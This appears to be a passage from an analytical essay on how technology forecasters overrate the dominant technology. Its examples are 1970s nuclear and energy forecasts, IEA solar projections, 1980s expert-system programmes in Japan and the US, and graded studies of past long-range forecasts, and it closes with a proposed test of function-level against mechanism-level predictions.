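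Most energy forecasters of the 1970s shared the second assumption, the one Jevons had made about coal. Craig and colleagues compared dozens of forecasts from that decade with what happened. Americans used 105 exajoules of energy in 2000, at the very bottom of the forecast range (an exajoule is a billion billion joules). Berkeley Lab recounts that one study extended growth of 3.6 percent a year and arrived at 201 exajoules. After the oil embargo of 1973 raised prices, people and firms found ways to use less energy, an ability that did not show up in a curve fitted to years of cheap oil. Models from the 1960s had tended to err on the low side, so forecasters did not always overestimate. They seem to have taken their growth rates from recent years. The one forecast that came close was by the physicist Amory Lovins, who did not start from the trend because he wanted to show that a future run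 on renewable energy was possible.

In *Forecasting* (1978), Ascher, a political scientist, reviewed fifty years of expert forecasts of population, the economy, energy, transport and technology. He used the term *assumption drag* to describe how forecasters keep using core assumptions after evidence has shown them to be out of date. American birth rates had fallen for generations, for example, and demographers in the 1940s went on assuming low fertility although births were already climbing. Fertility peaked in 1957, but many projections in the 1960s still assumed that families would stay large. Ascher concluded that a forecast's accuracy depended far more on its core assumptions than on its method, and that a simple recent forecast usually did better than a sophisticated old one. The idea spread to other fields. *Social Security and the Politics of Assumptions* (1985) names assumption drag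 as one of four reasons why forecasts for the American state pension system had gone wrong.

Forecasters can reasonably wait a while before revising a forecast. When one year's figures break a long trend, they cannot tell whether the trend has turned or the year was odd, and they would do worse if they abandoned the trend at every deviation. The AEC's forecasts of the 1960s had nearly the opposite fault. The commission rewrote them with each new batch of orders, though it was slow to revise its assumption about demand.

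French planners kept theirs for even longer. Global Chance's *Nuclear Power*, a critical history of the French programme, compares the official forecasts with the outcome. In 1973 the government's experts expected France to use 750 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2000, but the country used about 430. Demand growth had clearly slowed by the end of the 1970s, yet in their last reports the same experts still planned for 158 GW of reactors by 2000, about two and a half times what France built. Nuclear power did become dominant in France, but the forecasts were still wrong because they overestimated demand, and the country ended up with more reactors than it needed.

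In 1968, utilities in the Pacific Northwest of the United States planned to build 20 large power plants by 1990, most of them nuclear. A group of public utilities started five reactors and finished one, seven years late and at about eight times the original cost estimate. In 1983 the group defaulted on $2.25 billion of bonds.

### Where the rivals went

By the end of the 1970s, nuclear forecasts had come down a long way, but forecasters still treated the alternatives as fixed. In May 1979, four years after cancellations had begun to exceed new orders, GAO estimated that the country would have 340 GW of nuclear capacity by 2000 if existing trends continued. That was three and a half times the actual capacity in 2000. GAO expected demand to grow by 4.5 percent a year until 1990 and 3.75 percent a year after that.

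GAO explained its treatment of competing energy sources by arguing that prudent planners should not count on new technologies until someone had shown that they worked and were economical outside the laboratory. It projected that a group of small sources, including solar, geothermal and wood, would grow 32-fold by 2000, but from almost nothing. It assumed that utilities would stop burning natural gas by 2000, because the law at the time required them to phase it out. Congress repealed that law in 1987. Gas supplied about 16 percent of American electricity in 2000 and more than 40 percent in 2023.

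The rule of counting an unproven technology as close to zero is a sensible safeguard against wishful thinking when a planner is judging a single invention. Applying it to every unproven technology biases the total, because most fail but a few succeed, and the forecast assigns the demand those few would have met to coal and uranium.

GAO avoided the AEC's worst mistake by also working out what would happen if nuclear power stalled. It calculated that electricity use would have to grow by less than 3 percent a year with 152 GW of reactors, or less than 2.5 percent with 64 GW, to leave enough coal for other uses. The country ended up with about 98 GW, and generation grew by about 2.5 percent a year between 1978 and 2000. GAO had thought that only severe limits could hold growth so low. Even so, its full range of cases would have prepared a reader better than the figure of 340 alone.

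### Solar power, seen from the rival's side

A forecaster can make the same error without promoting the dominant technology, by projecting too little growth for its competitor. The best-known example is the International Energy Agency's projections for solar power, where the dominant technologies were coal and gas. The agency (IEA) advises governments of mostly rich countries and publishes the *World Energy Outlook* each year.

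| Edition | What its main scenario projected | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 180 GW of solar panels worldwide by 2024, or about 10 GW added each year | About 17 GW added in 2010 alone; the total passed 180 GW around the start of 2015 and was roughly 2,000 GW by the end of 2024 |
| 2017 | A little over 70 GW added each year, on average, to 2040 | Nearly 100 GW added in 2017; several times as much each year from 2023 |

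In both editions, the IEA projected average yearly additions for the decades ahead that were lower than what installers were managing in the year of publication. It corrected its starting point in every edition, then drew another nearly flat line from there. This is an unusually pure case of assumption drag, because the data were up to date and only the assumption about growth did not change.

The IEA replies that its scenarios are not forecasts. They show where a given set of government policies would lead, and the main scenario in these editions counted only policies that governments had adopted or announced. This explains part of the gap. Germany, China and others repeatedly strengthened their support for solar power, so a scenario limited to existing policy would have been too low every year even with perfect engineering assumptions. But panels also became cheaper as factories made more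 of them, and the cost of electricity from large solar farms fell by more than four-fifths during the 2010s. Assuming that policy stays fixed does not justify assuming that costs will stop falling as production grows.

The US government's energy statisticians have run into both problems. The Energy Information Administration reviewed its past projections and found that earlier editions had mostly assumed much slower technological development than occurred. Joseph DeCarolis, while head of the agency, told an audience at MIT that wind and solar power, and before them shale gas, had grown far faster than modellers anticipated. The agency does not call its main projection a forecast either, but people have sometimes read it as one. Many of them have little choice, because someone deciding whether to build a coal plant needs a view of the future, and the official scenario is often the only detailed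 one available.

By 2025 the world was adding between 500 and 700 GW of solar capacity a year, depending on the measure used. In the first half of that year, according to the research group Ember, solar power supplied nearly 9 percent of the world's electricity, about as much as nuclear power. Forecasters could now easily repeat the AEC's mistake with solar power by extending its recent growth. At the end of 2025 several market analysts, including BloombergNEF, expected installations to dip in 2026, largely because China, which had been installing more than half of the world's new panels, had stopped guaranteeing prices for new solar farms.

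## Expert systems: planning a decade of computing around one method

In the early 1980s, Japan and the United States each planned a ten-year programme of computing research in which programs would reason from written rules. Forecasters of steam and atomic power had mostly just assumed that their technology would dominate. The computing planners made the same assumption about their method, but they also founded institutes and designed computers to suit it, and set targets in units that meant little without it. Such targets can look like neutral measures of progress, which makes the assumption behind them hard to notice.

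### How an expert system works

An expert system has two parts: a list of if-then rules, and a program called an inference engine that applies them. People known as knowledge engineers interviewed specialists and wrote down what they knew as rules. Three rules are enough for a toy system that checks orders for computers:

1. If the order has a disk drive but no disk controller, add a controller board.
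2. If the order has more boards than slots, add a cabinet with five slots.
3. If the order has two cabinets and no cable between them, add a cable.

Suppose a customer orders a disk drive and five boards, in a cabinet with five slots. The engine finds that the drive has no controller and adds one, which makes six boards. Six boards do not fit into five slots, so the engine adds a second cabinet, and then a cable to connect the two. No rule mentions both disk drives and cables, but the engine can show why this drive requires a cable by listing the rules it used.

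The engine contains no knowledge of computers, so it can be used in another field with a different set of rules. Researchers made EMYCIN by removing the medical rules from MYCIN, a research program that advised doctors on antibiotics. Software firms sold such engines, known as shells, to customers, who added their own rules.

The method worked well for some jobs. Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC) used a program named R1, later XCON, to do a much larger version of the toy example's job for its VAX computers. By 1986 it was saving the company an estimated $40 million a year, according to a textbook passage quoted in *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?* (Muehlhauser, 2016). The chemical company DuPont had 100 expert systems in use, which together saved about $10 million a year. Forecasters who backed expert systems could therefore point to working products, unlike Summerfield with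 missile mail.

### Plans written in rules and inferences

Japan announced its Fifth Generation project in October 1981 and opened an institute to run it, ICOT, the following April. The Stanford computer scientist Edward Feigenbaum and the writer Pamela McCorduck made the project famous in the West with a 1983 book and published a long extract in a computer magazine the next year. The extract, *The fifth generation* (Feigenbaum and McCorduck, 1984), reported that the Japanese government planned to spend about $450 million over ten years and expected industry to at least match that. It compared artificial intelligence with the motor car in 1890, when the first machines already existed, and predicted that Japan would improve and mass-produce the new technology, perhaps gaining a decisive advantage over other countries by the mid-1990s.

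Their comparison assumes that engineers had already found the right basic design. That was unclear in 1890 even for cars, and around 1900 American factories were making more steam cars and more electric cars than petrol ones. John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research, summed up the book's forecast as knowledge engineering dominating computing by the 1990s. McCarthy (1983), in *Review of Feigenbaum and McCorduck*, expected the Japanese to build their machines, because that was straightforward engineering. He doubted that they could make computers intelligent within ten years, because that required scientific discoveries. When he visited ICOT and asked who was working on common sense, he was told that no one was.

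The project chose its method at the start. ICOT's *Aim of the Project* describes logical inference as the central function of future computers and logic programming as the way to write their software. In logic programming, the programmer states facts and rules, and the computer works out what follows. The engineers developed their own language from Prolog, an existing logic language, and designed both hardware and software around the new language. They measured speed in logical inferences per second (LIPS), where one inference is roughly one step of matching a question to a rule. Nishikawa, Yokota and colleagues, who designed an early single-user machine for the project, expected it to reach 20,000 to 30,000 LIPS. The project's target for its large parallel machines was 100 million LIPS.

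The American programme had military goals. *Strategic Computing* (1983), a plan from DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, proposed spending about $600 million over five years. It promised a vehicle that could drive itself cross-country, an assistant for fighter pilots, and a system to help naval commanders manage a battle. DARPA extrapolated from laboratory experiments to estimate how many rules each would need and how fast it would have to apply them.

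| System | Rules | Rules fired per second |
|---|---|---|
| Typical expert system in 1983 | 2,000 | 50 to 100 |
| Navigation for the self-driving vehicle | 6,500 | 7,000 |
| Naval battle management | 20,000 | (given only as 10 billion instructions) |
| Goal for expert systems in general | 30,000 | 12,000 |

Companies and investors placed similar bets. Several firms sold Lisp machines, computers designed for Lisp, the programming language most American AI researchers used. These machines were worth their extra cost only while AI software was written in Lisp and ordinary computers ran it too slowly. Early sales of expert-system software looked like proof of a large market. At a meeting of industry pioneers transcribed in the Computer History Museum's *AI* (2018), Brad Allen of Inference Corporation recalled that the firm was taking in a million dollars a month almost as soon as it shipped its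 product. He called this an illusion because the buyers were all early adopters, many of whom then found the product too expensive or decided to do the work themselves.

Estimates of the market's size differ widely because people counted different things. The textbook Muehlhauser quotes says the AI industry grew from a few million dollars in 1980 to billions in 1988, but that includes robots, vision systems and specialized hardware. A historian at the museum's meeting understood that most of the expert-system companies had reached annual revenues of $10 million to $30 million before they ran into trouble. Software Memories' *AI memories*, by an analyst who followed these companies in the 1980s, concludes that the expert-systems business never became very large.

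### How the targets lost their meaning

Japan reached its target. In the official *FGCS Project Evaluation Report*, Tärnlund put the parallel machines at about 100 million LIPS and called the results brilliant, but added that "these LIPS may not quite be the original LIPS". A likely reason is that the machines ran a new parallel language, KL1, which commits to one rule at each step, whereas Prolog can go back and try another rule if the first leads nowhere. Inferences in the two languages therefore involved different amounts of work.

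Even an unchanged unit would have measured effort, not results. Programmers commonly tested LIPS by having a computer reverse a list with a deliberately wasteful program. For a list of n items, that program takes

n(n + 1)/2 + n + 1

inferences, or 496 for a list of 30. A better program reverses the same list in about 32. It finishes roughly fifteen times sooner, yet the computer's score in LIPS hardly changes, because the number of inferences has fallen along with the time.

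DARPA knew that rules per second was a weak measure. It warned in its plan that the figures depended on many factors and were "for comparison purposes only", since later rules would be more complex. Firing one rule took tens of thousands of ordinary computer instructions, so 12,000 firings a second required between a hundred million and a billion instructions a second. A cheap laptop can now do that, but we can't tell from its speed whether it could drive a vehicle across country.

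Rules became useless as a unit of progress once a different method could do part of the job. By 1989 Dean Pomerleau, a student at Carnegie Mellon University, had trained a small neural network to steer a van along a road, using pictures of roads paired with the correct steering. The network had no rules, so nobody could measure its progress against the target of 6,500 rules. A target in rules per second depends on an unstated assumption about how much useful work each rule does. That assumption is specific to the method, just as the constants in a learning curve are specific to a product.

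Some goals in the same plan still applied after the method changed. For 1988 DARPA wanted a program that could recognize sentences from a 1,000-word vocabulary after adapting to the speaker. That year Sphinx, another program from Carnegie Mellon, recognized sentences from a vocabulary of about that size, spoken by people it had never heard. It relied mainly on statistics from speech recordings, not on rules from specialists. Anyone could still check it against the goal because DARPA's speech goals were function-level forecasts, unlike its rule counts, which were mechanism-level forecasts.

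### Why the rules were hard to get and keep

The greatest difficulty was getting the rules. *Strategic Computing* (Roland and Shiman, 2002), a history of the DARPA programme, reports that MYCIN's 475 rules had taken 20 person-years. That is about 24 rules per person per year, and at the same rate a system with 30,000 rules would have taken more than 1,200 person-years. Faster computers would not have helped much. DARPA identified collecting knowledge as the slowest part of building an expert system and proposed to have computers collect it directly from experts, text and data, but that was itself an unsolved research problem. When Feigenbaum asked the head of Fujitsu's laboratories what to tell Americans about the company's experience with expert systems, the answer was "Tell them it's too hard to get the knowledge."

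Rules also interfered with one another. Suppose a specialist adds a fourth rule to the toy system that removes any cabinet more than half empty. The second cabinet holds only one board, so the engine removes it, finds six boards for five slots, adds the cabinet again, and repeats the cycle forever. A former DEC engineer, commenting on Software Memories, described a similar problem with XCON. New rules sent the program into loops that took hours to trace, and the developers eventually added a kind of clock that forced rules to run in a fixed order. The engineer thought this gave up the method's main promise, that the program would choose the best rule by itself.

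Expert systems were also brittle: they failed badly just outside the area their rules covered. The same engineer remembered systems for diagnosing network faults that gave absurd answers to slightly unfamiliar problems, because they could not detect when a problem fell outside their rules. Paul Harmon, who wrote a newsletter on the industry, estimated at the museum's meeting that a set of rules would be out of date within a year or two unless someone maintained it. Human specialists keep learning from new cases, but most expert systems could not learn from data, so a person had to write every correction.

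The hardware had a different problem. Feigenbaum and McCorduck themselves wrote that information technology doubled in power about every two years. If a specialized machine starts out k times as fast as an ordinary one and does not improve, its lead lasts

2 × log₂(k) years

which is less than seven years for a machine ten times as fast. A manufacturer can keep the lead by improving its own machine just as quickly, but a small firm has to pay for this from far fewer sales. Phillips (1999), in *If It Works, It's Not AI*, a study of AI companies of the 1980s, lists among the causes of failure the improvement of ordinary chips, the firms' neglect of personal computers, and products that did not work with customers' existing systems. Lisp Machines Inc. went bankrupt in 1987, and its larger rival Symbolics followed in 1993.

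DARPA, like the forecasters of nuclear power, underestimated the alternative, in this case ordinary single-processor computers. It expected them to get faster by at most 20 to 30 percent a year, or about six to fourteenfold in ten years. From the mid-1980s, single-chip processors improved by roughly 50 percent a year, or nearly sixtyfold in ten years. DARPA used its low figure to argue for computers with many processors working in parallel. It was right about parallel computing in the long run, since today's AI runs on highly parallel chips, but those chips run neural networks rather than expert systems.

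### Expectations that bring in the money

Roland and Shiman's history shows how few people the planners relied on. DARPA gave contracts for general-purpose expert-system tools to two companies, Teknowledge and IntelliCorp, in case one failed. Feigenbaum, the country's leading advocate of expert systems, had helped found both, and his book urged the United States to answer the Japanese challenge at once. Both contracts would still fail if expert systems themselves were a dead end.

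This may not have been favouritism. DARPA received fifty proposals for work on expert systems and had outside specialists help to judge them. Roland and Shiman regard the two companies' proposals as the best available. In a young field, the people who know a technology well enough to judge it are mostly those whose careers depend on it. But DARPA could have found informed doubters. Marvin Minsky and Roger Schank, two leading AI researchers, told reporters in 1984 that expert systems used programming techniques some twenty years old, which cheaper computers had merely made practical.

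The sociologist Robert Merton used the term *self-fulfilling prophecy* in 1948 for a false belief that leads people to act in ways that make it come true. Technology forecasts can work similarly. Chipmakers scheduled their research around the expected doubling of chip capacity, and suppliers prepared equipment to match, which helped the doubling happen. In AI, partly in response to the Japanese announcement, the British government restored research money it had cut and American companies formed a joint research firm. DARPA's annual AI budget rose from $14 million to $44 million. This funding soon led to many more expert systems, as forecasters had predicted.

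Expectations can also deprive a rival method of funding. In 1969 Minsky and Seymour Papert published a book proving that simple neural networks could not do certain things, and funding for neural network research soon fell to almost nothing, according to the textbook that Muehlhauser quotes. When planners compared the methods in 1983, expert systems had products and neural networks had few results, partly because earlier planners had expected little of them. McCarthy saw a similar danger in the new enthusiasm, which he thought was drawing too many students away from basic research. He also warned against a single government plan, because the group with the best political skills might get its ideas adopted.

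Money made part of the forecast come true by paying for companies, machines and more rules, but it did not make rules easy to obtain or stop them from going out of date. War on the Rocks puts DARPA's spending on the programme at more than $1 billion between 1983 and 1993.

### How many people were really misled

Muehlhauser's study is the main evidence that AI experts in general did not make this mistake in the 1980s. He read several histories of AI and traced many published forecasts back to their sources. He concluded that the enthusiasm of the early 1980s was mainly about useful products for narrow tasks, and that few experts then expected human-level AI in the medium term. The collection of forecasts he examined includes only three made by individuals between 1971 and 1992 that predict something like human-level AI. All three extrapolated computing power until it matched an estimate of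 the human brain's, and they seem to have had little to do with expert systems.

Senior researchers were worried about the hype while it was still growing. At a 1984 panel, Drew McDermott warned that support could collapse in an "AI winter" if the field disappointed the public. But Muehlhauser calls his own evidence mixed, and the two most prominent documents of the time were optimistic. Feigenbaum and McCorduck wrote of machine intelligence "faster, deeper, better than human intelligence", and DARPA promised to mechanize the reasoning of human experts in many fields. The bias seems to have been strongest among the promoters of expert systems and the governments they influenced.

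The forecasts also failed in a different way from a prediction that steam would power aircraft. Expert systems never took over most of the jobs their promoters had in mind, so no later technology had to displace them. In many fields, such as medical diagnosis, people kept doing the work. The promoters mainly overestimated how likely the method was to take over, not how long it would last once it had.

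Rule-based programs lasted in some narrow jobs. Software firms dropped the name "expert system" and sold them as "rules engines". Neuron Data, one of the later expert-system companies, became part of Fair Isaac, the credit-scoring company. American Express was already using an expert system to support credit decisions in the 1980s. Phillips reports that people in the industry joked that a program which succeeded was no longer AI. Counting only the products still called expert systems therefore makes the method seem to have disappeared more completely than it did.

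### A guess that turned out better

The British mathematician I. J. Good expected a different technology almost twenty years before these plans. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that could far surpass any human in every intellectual activity. Good thought it would most likely contain "vast artificial neural circuitry". It would learn from experience through positive and negative reinforcement, much like a child, and would need to handle ordinary language with ease. This description broadly fits today's leading AI systems, though none yet meets his full definition.

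Good started from the brain, the only device known to be intelligent, and noticed that it did a vast number of things at once while the computers of 1965 did them one at a time. He did less well on hardware, suggesting that artificial neurons might communicate through tiny radio transmitters, and worse on dates. In 1962 he guessed that machines would be tackling the hardest problems in science by 1978, and in 1970 he moved his estimate for an ultraintelligent machine to about 1994, give or take ten years.

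Good was also careful about how much he claimed. He assumed a neural network "for definiteness" and allowed that a parallel machine might not be necessary. He declined to guess what principles later machines would use, since ultraintelligent machines would design them. His best-known argument, that such machines would set off an "intelligence explosion" by designing still better ones, does not depend on neural networks, and neither do several other risk arguments written before deep learning. We should be careful about how much credit we give him for the neural networks, because researchers made many guesses about the future of AI in the 1960s, and people now quote his partly because it came true.

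## What graded collections of old forecasts show

We can't learn how often forecasters go wrong from famous cases like Good's neural networks and Summerfield's missile mail, because hardly anyone quotes ordinary forecasts. To find out, someone has to grade every forecast in a book or report, including the dull ones, against what happened. Open Philanthropy, a foundation that wanted to know how far to rely on forecasts made ten or more years ahead, found only a handful of systematic studies of such forecasts and thought they all had many limitations.

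### Kahn and Wiener's hundred innovations

In 1967 Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener published *The Year 2000*, which lists a hundred technical innovations that they called very likely by the end of the century. Albright (2002), in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, had a panel grade the list, and fewer than half of the items passed.

Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from "The Year 2000"*, describes how eight experts rated each item from 1 to 5. A 1 meant a remarkable prediction that had come true, a 2 a good one that had come true, a 3 "not yet", a 4 plainly wrong, and a 5 "What were they thinking?" An item passed if its average was 2 or lower, and about 45 did. This rule was strict, because a single 3 was enough to fail an item unless another judge gave it a 1. An item with seven 2s and one 3, for example, averaged 2.125 and failed.

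The judges also disagreed greatly about how many items had happened. They mostly agreed about direct satellite broadcasts to homes, but not about "new techniques for keeping physically fit", which could mean almost anything. Other graders were harsher than the panel. Rantanen (2007) called some of the forecasts incredibly accurate but counted only about 20 of the hundred as realized by 2000.

Even the panel's 45 percent was far below what Kahn and Wiener seem to have expected. They wrote that they would probably agree with 90 to 95 percent of the estimates behind the list. That is ambiguous, but they also listed 25 "less likely" innovations, which they described as even-money bets, give or take a factor of five. Odds between 1 to 5 and 5 to 1 correspond to probabilities between 17 and 83 percent. Muehlhauser points out that items on the main list must then have had probabilities above 83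 percent. He concludes that the two were hugely overconfident, though he grants that they denied trying to predict any particular aspect of the future.

### Larger samples and stricter dates

Open Philanthropy commissioned the largest of these studies, *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (Mullins 2018). Mullins took 761 gradeable forecasts from 16 documents published between 1964 and 2000, on subjects from space technology to the growth of cities, and could establish what had happened for 435. She counted a forecast as successful if the event occurred within 30 percent of the forecast period on either side of the predicted date, so a forecast made in 1990 for 2000 allowed any year from 1997 to 2003. When the forecaster had given a range of dates, she used that range instead.

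By this rule, 152 forecasts succeeded, or 35 percent. Technology forecasts were about average at 37 percent, population forecasts slightly better at 41 percent, and economic forecasts worst at under 20 percent. *The Year 2000* scored 12 out of 32, counting forecasts from the whole book and not just the famous list. The true rate for all 761 forecasts could be anywhere from 20 percent, if every ungraded forecast failed, to 63 percent, if every one succeeded.

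Mullins calculated that a random guess would have succeeded 21 percent of the time, and concluded that every method of forecasting beat guessing. Her figures do not support this for expert opinion, which succeeded 17 percent of the time. She tested whether each method did significantly worse than guessing, and passing that test does not show that a method did better. Forecasts from trends, models and scenarios did clearly beat guessing. The expert forecasts came almost entirely from one 1964 survey, so they are weak evidence against experts in general.

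Forecasts more than 20 years ahead succeeded about as often as those for 10 years (36 and 34 percent), but they were graded more leniently. A ten-year forecast could miss by three years and still count as a success, and a thirty-year forecast could miss by nine.

*An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye and colleagues, 2013), from an earlier project by the same research firm, applied the same 30 percent rule to about 300 technology forecasts and found that accuracy fell as the horizon lengthened. The success rate was 38 or 39 percent for forecasts up to ten years ahead and 14 percent for longer ones. Mullins's technology forecasts had a much higher success rate, 37 percent, even though all of them were for at least ten years ahead.

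The choice of documents probably explains much of the disagreement. Among the documents from which Mullins graded at least 20 forecasts, success rates ranged from 16 percent for the 1964 expert survey to 68 percent for a NASA report on space. Fye and colleagues also dropped forecasts of more than 20 years as outliers, so their study provides little evidence about the horizons where a change of technology is most likely.

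Military forecasts seem to have done better, at least under a more generous rule. Kott and Perconti (2018), in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, collected 81 predictions for 2020 from five sources of the 1990s, one of them an adventure novel by an army intelligence officer. Ten senior scientists working for the US Army graded the predictions and gave partial credit to those that were half right. A technology counted as having arrived if any advanced country had a tested and qualified system, or if anyone was selling it or using it even experimentally. Kott and Perconti judged overall accuracy "quite high", though it differed sharply between information-handling technologies and those with physical effects.

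The graders had good reason not to require wide use, since armies often wait for a war before buying. But they also removed the forecasters' caveats, changing "X may be available if research goes well" to "X will be available". This makes a cautious forecaster look more confident and could raise or lower the score.

In *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940*, Wise (1976) graded predictions by Americans and found that fewer than half had come true or were coming true. Experts in a field did no better than other people. *Learning from Past Forecasts and Assessments* reports that success rates varied by field, from 18 percent for housing to 78 percent for the best. In most of these collections, between a third and a half of long-range technology forecasts succeed, but the figure depends too heavily on the sample and the scoring rule to be of much use as a base rate.

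### Why the computing forecasts did better

Albright sorted Kahn and Wiener's list into nine fields. The panel judged about 80 percent of the forecasts about computers and communication correct, but less than about half in every other field. Fye and colleagues also found that forecasts about computers and robots did better in their sample, but they could not explain why from their data.

Kahn and Wiener put business computers on the same "very likely" list as human hibernation lasting months or years, which the panel rated among the four worst forecasts of all. This seems to count against the explanation that forecasters understood computing better than other fields. Albright argues that by 1967 anyone could see computers and communications getting steadily cheaper and more capable, and that these trends made accurate long-range forecasts possible. But if Kahn and Wiener had drawn that conclusion,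 they should have been surer about computing than about other fields.

Forecasters could not pick the winning technology from a visible trend alone, either. That same year the Atomic Energy Commission assumed nuclear power would keep growing steeply, and its forecast for 1980 was nearly three times too high. In the mid-1960s Fairchild, a leading chip maker, sold integrated circuits for less than they cost to make, much as General Electric did with its early reactors. Fairchild's costs then fell below its prices, while the cost of building reactors rose sharply.

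The other explanation is that the forecasters were lucky. Engineers had invented the integrated circuit less than ten years before *The Year 2000* appeared, and it kept improving throughout the period the book covered. If so, the 80 percent figure is weaker evidence than it seems. A hundred items in nine fields is about eleven per field, and most of those in computing depended on a long fall in the cost of electronics. Their success is therefore closer to one correct forecast than to several independent ones. The forecasts that Fye and colleagues graded don't settle whether this was luck, because those about computing benefited from the same fall in cost.

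Luck was probably the main reason these forecasts succeeded, but their wording helped. Of the four forecasts that the panel rated highest, one was for "pervasive business use of computers" and another for cheap, high-capacity communication. Neither mentions integrated circuits, so both could still have come true if something equally cheap had replaced those circuits. In 1967 most computers kept their working memory in tiny magnetic rings called cores, which memory chips replaced in the 1970s. A forecast of vast, cheap core memories by 2000 would rightly have been judged wrong, even though computers did acquire vast, cheap memories.

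We also don't know how hard the computing forecasts were to make. Many large companies already used computers in 1967, and as Muehlhauser notes, nobody asked other experts at the time how likely each of the hundred innovations seemed. If most experts would have thought business computing very likely, Kahn and Wiener deserve little credit for predicting it.

### What the graders did not record

None of these studies gives separate success rates for forecasts that named a mechanism and forecasts that did not. Mullins recorded six attributes of each forecast: its method, time frame, subject, place of origin, region concerned and publication type. Kott and Perconti came closest to making the distinction. They noted that a forecaster may have in mind a component, a complete system, or a capability that "some, possibly unspecified, system" will provide. The last is a function-level forecast, but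 they had their experts grade every forecast as if it concerned a system.

Wise came closest to testing for this bias directly. He compared predictions of the status quo with predictions of change and found no significant difference in accuracy. If forecasters generally gave existing technology too much credit, one might expect the status quo predictions to do worse, but predictions of change can have the same bias. The Atomic Energy Commission predicted enormous change while relying entirely on the technology it favoured. Anyone who predicted in 1890 that steam would soon power aircraft was also predicting change based on an existing technology.

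Other researchers are more confident that the bias exists, but their evidence is less systematic. In *Expert forecast and realized outcomes in technology foresight*, Apreda, Bonaccorsi and colleagues (2019) revisited a study of medical devices after five years. They found that experts had wrongly expected some technologies to succeed and wrongly dismissed others, and blamed the experts' inability to keep thinking in terms of functions. This explanation resembles the distinction between function-level and mechanism-level forecasts, but it is based on one exercise over a short period, with no comparison of success rates.

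In *Lessons and pitfalls from failed technology futures*, Geels and Smit (2000) observe that people expect established technologies to continue along their present trajectories forever. Their companion article, *Failed technology futures* (2000), examines past expectations of how information technology would affect traffic and transport, and identifies seven features that point to common pitfalls. It also argues that bold early promises help to bring a technology about, and that sober assessments normally replace them as it develops. If so, a collection of early forecasts will contain many made partly to win support, and a low success rate will exaggerate how badly forecasters judge the future.

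*What we got wrong*, from the European Union's security think tank (EUISS), lists status quo bias first among six reasons for failed predictions. It gives vivid examples but no counts. It also shows the bias itself in a small way, asserting that translation will always need a human because computers lack humour and cultural awareness. Like Wells on submarines, it treats the faults of existing machines as permanent.

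Most scoring rules also make bias toward the dominant technology hard to detect, because they test whether something exists or has happened, while the bias concerns which device does most of a job. A forecast that nuclear power stations would exist in 1980 counts as correct, even if the forecaster privately expected them to supply half the country's electricity.

### Two famous forecasters

Grading only the outcome of a forecast can also hide a mistake about the mechanism. In 1964 the science fiction writer Isaac Asimov described life in 2014. The press later widely praised his accuracy, though Kott and Perconti know of no one who has measured it. Asimov expected household appliances to have no cords, which is partly true, but he expected them to run on batteries containing radioactive isotopes. These would be an inexpensive by-product of the fission plants that would by then supply over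 half of humanity's power. A grader who checked only for cords would give him some credit and miss a very clear case of the bias, since he had assumed that the most exciting energy source of 1964 would power household appliances in 2014.

The inventor Ray Kurzweil made nearly the opposite mistake. He holds that when one technology reaches its limits another takes over, so progress in computing and many other fields keeps accelerating regardless of the device. In 2001 he applied this idea to medicine and predicted that within ten years it would be adding more than a year to remaining life expectancy every year. American life expectancy was then rising by about a fifth of a year annually, and the rise did not speed up. Peter Diamandis, who founded Singularity University with Kurzweil, has credited him with an 86 percent success rate, counting 115 of 147 predictions as correct and another 12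 as nearly correct. But the life expectancy forecast shows that a forecaster can get the trend wrong even without specifying a technology.

### A test that no one has run

To measure the bias, a researcher could code each old forecast as function-level or mechanism-level, then compare success rates at different horizons. The coding rule could come from engineering. *Functions and failures*, by Apreda, Bonaccorsi and colleagues, describes a function as a verb and an object, such as "carry letters", in words that cover every existing or possible device. A forecast would be function-level if a coder could rewrite it this way without losing anything, and mechanism-level if the rewriting removed a device.

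Whoever codes the forecasts should not know which ones came true. The table illustrates the rule with six of Kahn and Wiener's items. The coding and the verdicts on each job are rough judgments made in hindsight. Five of the six items also come from the panel's four best and four worst, so for both reasons the success rates are uninformative.

| Item in the list | Level | Did people do the job by 2000? | With the named device? |
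|---|---|---|---|
| 70. Simple, cheap home video recording | Function | Yes | None named |
| 71. Cheap, high-capacity communication, "perhaps" by satellite, laser or light pipe | Function, with devices suggested | Yes | Largely |
| 35. Human hibernation for months or years | Function | No | None named |
| 74. Pervasive business use of computers | Mechanism, very broad | Yes | Yes |
| 82. Direct broadcasts from satellites to homes | Mechanism | Yes | Yes |
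| 27. Nuclear explosives for excavation and mining | Mechanism | Yes | Hardly ever |

Some items are hard to code. "Computer" names a device, but the term covers almost any machine that processes information, so a coder would also have to record how general it is. The "perhaps" in item 71 matters too, because it shows that Kahn and Wiener were suggesting devices, not committing to them. Their caution was justified, since optical fibres ("light pipes") became the main carriers of long-distance traffic and satellites carried much less.

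The grade for item 27 depends heavily on the scoring rule. The Soviet Union set off more than a hundred nuclear explosions for civilian purposes between 1965 and 1988, some of them to move earth. That would be enough for success under the rule Kott and Perconti used, but Albright's panel rated the forecast among the four worst. Miners went on using chemical explosives and machines, so the forecast failed for the same reason as missile mail, because the new technology never replaced the existing one.

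Comparing only success rates would also be unfair to mechanism-level forecasts. They should fail more often even if nobody is biased, because they have to be right about more things. Someone who predicts that steam will carry people through the air, for example, has to be right about steam as well as flight. The researcher would have to grade each of these forecasts twice, as in the table, first on whether people did the job on time and then on whether they used the named device. The revealing cases are those where people did the job on time but with a different device, and there should be more of them at longer horizons.

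The test would need far more forecasts than anyone has yet graded. Suppose the true success rates were 45 percent for function-level forecasts and 30 percent for mechanism-level ones. To have four chances in five of detecting the difference at the usual 5 percent significance level, a researcher needs about

7.84 × (0.45 × 0.55 + 0.30 × 0.70) ÷ (0.45 − 0.30)² ≈ 160

forecasts in each group, or some 640 to make the comparison at two horizons. Mullins had 128 technology forecasts altogether. Forecasts from the same book tend to succeed or fail together, which pushes the required number higher still.

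Even then, the result would show only how often another technology replaced the device named in the forecast. Few forecasters stated how likely they thought replacement was, and judging whether they underrated it requires a separate estimate of how often dominant technologies are replaced over ten, twenty or thirty years.

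## How long dominant technologies last, and how long deep learning might

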